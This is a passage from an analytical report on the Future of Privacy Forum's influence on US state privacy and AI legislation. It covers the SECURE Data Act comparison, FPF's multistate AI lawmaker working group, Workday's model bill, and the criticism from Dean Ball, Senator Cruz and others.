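The Virginia and Minnesota cases show that FPF had unusual access to lawmakers, who treated it as neutral. Feathers and Ng did not report any clause that FPF had written or weakened. Zeng and colleagues list FPF among advocacy and lobbying groups "with Big Tech ties", but it plays a part in only one of their seven state case studies, Virginia. They argue that Gray made an industry bill there more credible, which is plausible even if every answer she gave was correct. For example, a senator who asks whether other states allow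 private lawsuits over privacy violations, and is correctly told that hardly any do, may conclude that the bill is moderate.

### FPF's criticism of Utah's law

There is also evidence that FPF does not simply praise what industry supports. In 2022 Utah passed a privacy law that technology companies favoured and that Zeng and colleagues rank among the weakest in the country. In FPF's *Utah Consumer Privacy Act Passes State Legislature*, senior counsel Keir Lamont said the law had "significantly fewer privacy protections than leading state frameworks". Lamont had recently held one of the industry seats on the Virginia committee, representing the Computer & Communications Industry Association. More than a third of the association's members also funded FPF. His move to FPF fits the critics' picture of a revolving door, although his statement about the Utah law does not support that picture.

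The statement is of limited value because Lamont made it after the legislature had voted, and he did not ask the governor for a veto. According to Feathers and Ng, Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that called for stronger protections during the public hearings. Lamont did call for a national law with "strong baseline standards", which is consistent with FPF's statement to The Markup that it supports strong comprehensive privacy legislation, but the word "baseline" leaves open whether states could go further.

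### The SECURE Data Act

The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans drafted and which was introduced in April 2026, allows a more direct comparison. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, call it the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. The Future of Privacy Forum analysed the bill soon after its introduction, in *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, and Fitzgerald testified against it for EPIC in June.

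| Issue | FPF's analysis | EPIC's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Broad. Could displace general privacy laws and state laws on biometrics, health data and data brokers, after litigation | Strips people of rights they already have |
| Private lawsuits | None, as in every comparable state law except California's, which allows them for data breaches | None, so people cannot enforce the individual rights the bill relies on |
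| One browser setting for opting out | Not required, although a growing number of states require it | Not required, although state laws already protect 80 million Americans this way |
| Impact assessments | "Notably absent"; all but three states require them | Absent; 19 of 22 state laws require them |
| Limits on collecting data | Tied to the purposes a company discloses, as in most states | Companies can collect data for any purpose they disclose |

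The two organisations hardly disagree about what the bill contains. FPF calls it narrow and says it is consistently less demanding than California's law. FPF also identified a possible gap that Fitzgerald does not mention. The bill's rights for people over their data do not apply to pseudonymous data, which a company can link to a person only by using information it stores separately. FPF thought the wording debatable but warned that this exemption might extend to the rule requiring consent for sensitive data, which no state's general privacy law allows. An organisation trying to promote the bill would have had little reason to point this out.

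Fitzgerald concludes that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. FPF neither supports nor opposes the bill, even though it contains the preemption that, according to Bloomberg Law, FPF was promoting in 2019. FPF calls a federal law "long overdue", welcomes Congress's renewed attention and offers the generous reading that the sponsors probably left things out to have room for negotiation. By contrast, the think tank ITIF, which defended Google against EFF's complaint in 2015, argues openly for the bill in *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* (2026).

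FPF's choice of comparison is harder to defend as neutral, because it measures the bill mainly against state laws that share the Washington bill's structure. This makes a rule that most of those states have adopted look ordinary. In FPF's official statement on the bill, Matthew Reisman, its vice-president for US policy, calls the states' common framework a "consensus model". Fitzgerald replies to the bill's supporters that these laws spread because technology companies drafted the model and lobbied for it, and that consumer groups opposed them throughout. She compares the bill with Maryland's stricter law, which limits collection to what a requested product or service needs, and with the federal bill that a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022.

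FPF could reasonably answer that a guide to existing law has to use existing laws, and that most of its readers want to know how the bill would change their obligations. Reisman also asks whether a federal law should include the states' newer protections for health data, minors' data and location, and he wants consumer advocates and state regulators consulted alongside industry. But calling the framework a consensus leaves out that consumer and privacy groups never agreed to it. A legislator who read only FPF's analysis would learn that the bill is weak by state standards, but would not see EPIC's argument that those standards are too low.

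## State AI bills and the defence of neutral convening

FPF advised lawmakers in Virginia and Minnesota on individual bills. From 2023 it also ran a standing forum for state lawmakers, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind that state's privacy law, started the group, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting in September 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. A month later, Axios reported that about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks. By October 2024, FPF counted over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states.

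An eleven-member steering committee chaired by Maroney chose the topics. Its members were seven Democratic legislators, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy regulator. One of the Democrats was Steve Elkins, who had invited FPF's Stacey Gray to testify in Minnesota in 2021. Open sessions, where outside experts spoke, alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff, and participants could not reveal who had said what. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, FPF handled administration, helped find speakers and acted as a "neutral facilitator". Companies that belonged to FPF had no contact with the group unless the steering committee invited one to speak.

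FPF also said the group did not aim to advance specific policies, but in practice the group it hosted had a legislative programme. Maroney told Axios that he hoped to "develop some good model legislation". In December 2024, some 60 lawmakers from 32 states promised draft model bills within weeks, in an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) reported that members planned to introduce bills based on Colorado's and Connecticut's texts in at least a dozen states. Each draft formally belonged to the lawmakers who wrote it, and the letter said that no draft implied anyone else's endorsement.

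### The case for convening

In effect, FPF defends this work by arguing that state lawmakers need technical expertise and that a forum of companies, academics and advocates can supply it. On this account, the lawmakers decide what to discuss and FPF endorses none of their bills, so FPF can host them without promoting its funders' interests.

Lawmakers do need the expertise. In late 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican on the steering committee, circulated a draft bill that banned any AI system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without that person's consent. Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, pointed out that every language model can do this, so Texas might have unintentionally outlawed most chatbots. The draft reflects less well on the forum, because Capriglione had belonged to a group with regular access to experts and still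 made the mistake.

The balance of FPF's invited experts is disputed. On 27 January 2025, FPF streamed two feedback sessions on the members' draft bills. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) both spoke and asked for a private right of action. But CFA complained in its *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) that the "vast majority" of invited speakers came from industry and offered ways to weaken the bills. One of them was Bethany Abbate (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025), who represented SIIA, the trade body that wrote the Student Privacy Pledge with FPF. CFA gave no count and was an interested party, but the imbalance is plausible. Trade associations have more people to send, so a convener that wants balance has to limit their places.

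The claim that lawmakers set the agenda is better supported. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* reported that legislators from Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia held a news conference in April 2024 to warn technology companies not to obstruct AI regulation. A group under the companies' control would be very unlikely to produce such an event. Still, FPF had some influence over what members heard, since it suggested speakers and screened experts who volunteered. The confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from knowing how it used that influence.

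FPF said only that it "typically" gave no endorsements. An adviser can shape a bill without endorsing it, by telling the sponsor which definitions will work. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, September 2024) reports that FPF "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" as well as helping to convene the group. The report is a fair sample of FPF's public advice. It describes the views of industry and civil rights groups on the most contested question, how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies, and supports neither side.

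They were less reserved about dividing duties between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. They called this "important for effective AI regulation" and explained that developers often cannot see how customers use their products. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that large technology companies had argued for putting more of the burden on deployers in the European Union. Some human rights groups there also liked the idea, so FPF's view is only weak evidence of alignment with industry.

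FPF also leaves out the group's purpose, which was to make state bills more alike. Maroney said the technology industry had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that it disliked a patchwork of state laws. At a conference for AI governance professionals, he said that shared definitions would make it "a little easier for you guys to comply", according to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*. Fifty similar laws would give companies some of the benefit they seek from preemption. Uniformity can also help consumers, but only if the shared text gives them strong protections.

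### Workday's model bill

In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a confidential model bill that Workday, which sells human resources software, had circulated among state lawmakers. Bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington closely resembled parts of it. Workday denied lobbying on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island.

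The model bill covered an automated tool only if someone had designed or modified it to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision, such as whom to hire. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". The bill also required impact assessments but no independent audits, and gave workers no right to sue.

Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications before choosing someone. Under Workday's wording, the employer can say that the recruiter controlled the decision, so the law does not apply, even though no human looked at the other 950. Colorado's 2024 AI law instead covers a system that is a "substantial factor", meaning that its output helps make the decision and could change the result, which would cover the scoring. California's privacy regulator at first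 proposed to cover any system that "facilitates" a decision, and companies objected that this might include the spreadsheet listing the candidates.

Workday told The Record that the law should distinguish decisions made by software from decisions made by an informed person who uses the software's output and remains accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". The recruiter in the example would formally count as accountable, but she cannot correct a score she has never seen. At the time, Workday was also defending a lawsuit by a job applicant who said its software discriminated by race, age and disability, which the company denied.

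A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's group on 1 March 2024. The article does not name FPF, although Axios had already reported that Maroney was working through FPF. FPF therefore helped run the forum where Workday spoke, but there is no evidence that it invited the company or passed on the model bill. Maroney said that Workday itself had sent him the text. The talk came too late to explain the wording of the six bills, which their sponsors had introduced in January and February.

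The group's leading bills did not adopt Workday's threshold. Rice and colleagues trace "controlling factor" to a 2023 California bill and "substantial factor" to Maroney's 2024 bill, from which Colorado took it. Industry did better on the other two points, because the usual framework relied on companies' own assessments and on enforcement by the attorney general.

The advocates who spoke to The Record criticised Workday and the bills, not FPF. On that side, CFA came closest to criticising FPF's convening directly when it complained about the speakers, but its complaint was aimed at the group rather than FPF. The people who attacked FPF by name over AI thought the bills were too strict.

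### The charge of importing European law

In his newsletter, Ball called FPF the leader of a multistate effort to regulate AI through civil rights law. He noted that four members of the steering committee had written "strikingly similar" bills: Michelle Maldonado in Virginia, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, Maroney in Connecticut and Capriglione in Texas. All four bills aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unlawfully treats a protected group unequally or has an unequal impact on it. Companies would have to manage this risk and write impact assessments before anyone had shown harm.

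Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, extended the argument by listing similar bills in twelve states and comparing their text with the European Union's AI Act, which puts detailed obligations on "high-risk" systems. Virginia's bill exempted systems that "perform a narrow procedural task", along with three other kinds of system, in almost the same words as the European law. He added that FPF's staff had written broadly supportive articles about the bills and that lawmakers had publicly thanked them. He concluded that part of FPF's role was to export European technology rules to American states.

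Ball wrote that nearly all the large technology companies funded FPF, but said he was not claiming that any of them supported the bills. In 2024 he had written that a well-funded policy organisation drafted the core of the Texas bill, but by February 2025 he thought it "impossible to say who 'led'" the effort.

Most of the similarities can be explained without FPF. CSIS found that the European and state definitions of AI both come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from Europe's data protection law, but it was already in the privacy statutes of Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut. Lawmakers also copied one another openly. Maroney's bill failed in 2024 but became the model for Colorado's law.

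The remaining similarities are the four exemptions, evidently taken from the AI Act, and a rule on labelling AI-generated content that CSIS also thinks the Virginia drafters copied. Any legislative aide could have copied these provisions, and Ball offered no draft or email showing that FPF did. He also wrote that nearly every legislator on the committee had introduced such a bill, but his list, with Colorado added, covers only six of the committee's nine states. Legislators who volunteer to lead a group on AI legislation are also likely to write AI bills anyway.

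Copied phrases are weak evidence of how strict a law is. Virginia's bill had about 6,000 words, while the AI Act has almost 90,000. CSIS counted nineteen requirements for developers of high-risk systems under the AI Act and two under Virginia's bill. The European law regulates each product and lets inspectors withdraw it from sale. Virginia's bill would have regulated companies' procedures, accepted compliance with industry standards as meeting most duties, and left enforcement to the attorney general. Ball was right that the bills would have created new paperwork for many businesses, but calling them an import of "major parts" of the AI Act was an exaggeration.

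Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case against what he called the group's "copycat bills". He also confronted Polonetsky on social media on 24 January 2025 about FPF's part in promoting them, according to a news extract in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. In February Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data analytics company Palantir, wrote in an opinion piece for Fox News (2025), without offering evidence, that FPF was "busy drafting state bills". He also wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to it under President Biden.

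Lonsdale also argued that large technology companies would benefit, because they could afford to comply and start-ups could not. His argument partly reconciles the two opposed criticisms, since a law can be burdensome and still favour the biggest firms. Workday's support for the group fits his theory. But the US Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, both fought the Virginia bill, which suggests that much of industry did not expect to benefit from it.

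### FPF's reply and withdrawal

Polonetsky answered on 25 February 2025 in the statement that put FPF's private funding at over 90 percent. He wrote that FPF did not work to import European-style regulation and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that such regulation would not suit the United States. He also wrote that FPF "did not play any role" in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had prepared with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a prominent conservative group.

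The point about the foundation is a good answer to the claim that FPF wrote the bill, but denying "any role" went too far. *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) shows that FPF had hosted a session for public comments on the bill less than a month earlier. Hosting that session did not amount to drafting the bill, but it was the kind of work FPF calls convening.

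In the same statement, Polonetsky announced that FPF would stop supporting the working group so that "misperceptions" about it would not damage FPF's wider reputation, though FPF still described the programme as proper. FPF's language had also changed. In October 2024 Tatiana Rice, who ran the work for FPF, had spoken of promoting "the safe and equitable use of AI", while Polonetsky now stressed American leadership and winning against China. FPF had plainly responded to outside pressure, but the visible pressure came from commentators and a new government, not from donors.

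### Senator Cruz's letter

Six weeks after the withdrawal, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, wrote to Polonetsky about two federal grants. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had awarded them in February 2024 for a research network on sharing data while protecting privacy. FPF's original press release said the grants would "Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence", meaning Biden's order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. FPF then retitled the release to refer to "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" and removed its references to equity.

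Cruz documented the change with an archived copy of the page from December 2024, and this is the strongest part of his letter. FPF could easily have added a dated note to the page. The rest of the letter has less support. Cruz wondered how far the grants had influenced FPF's work in the states, but he gave no evidence that they had, and Polonetsky had already denied it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz's office called FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas bill. The letter includes no draft or message to support this. It cites FPF's comments on the Connecticut bill and an FPF article about Colorado's law.

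Cruz demanded FPF's records on the working group, a list of all its AI meetings since January 2024 and every web page it had changed since the election, all by 21 April 2025. There is no public sign that FPF answered or that the committee took the matter further. FPF's messages with lawmakers would be the best evidence of whether it was neutral, but they remain private.

### The bills and the forum since 2025

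Most of the bills failed or were narrowed. Virginia's bill passed the state senate by 21 votes to 19, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, saying it would harm job creation and investment. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #5* (2025) called it "an extremely weak version of this type of bill" and saw some benefit in the veto.

Capriglione had introduced a much narrower Texas bill ten days before. A researcher interviewed in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (Lima-Strong, 2025) said the new bill dropped the general rules on discrimination in important decisions and dealt mainly with government use of AI. Texas enacted it. The Connecticut senate passed a version of Maroney's bill reduced mostly to transparency rules, but even that version did not become law.

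Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* reported that companies and consumer groups backed rival replacements for Colorado's statute at a special session in 2025, and that lawmakers delayed the statute instead of replacing it. They returned to it in 2026. The approach still had supporters elsewhere. In January 2026, Kristen Gonzalez, who had sat on the steering committee, chaired a hearing on her New York AI Act with six panels of witnesses, according to the New York State Senate (2026).

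Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy now runs a similar forum. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced its first meeting for 26 September 2025. The forum is separate from the old group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described it as a fresh start. But it works in much the same way, with a steering committee of legislators, a confidentiality rule and a promise of neutrality. FPF can fairly point out that a university chose the same format. Unlike FPF, however, Princeton's centre is part of a university and does not sell memberships to the companies that the bills would regulate.

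FPF still reports on state AI bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published in October, covered 210 bills from 42 states, chosen because they were likely to affect what companies must do. Other trackers counted over 1,000 bills. The selection suits FPF's members, and the report is open about how it was made. The report also excludes bills focused on housing as less likely to bind AI companies. That is debatable, since CFA was supporting an Oregon bill that year to ban software that helps landlords coordinate rents.

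Gluck and colleagues report both the fear of European-style overregulation and the reply that the state bills were far narrower than the EU's AI Act. They also note that the Texas law, which free-market critics had welcomed as a retreat from Europe's approach, still contains a list of prohibited government uses of AI much like the one in the AI Act.
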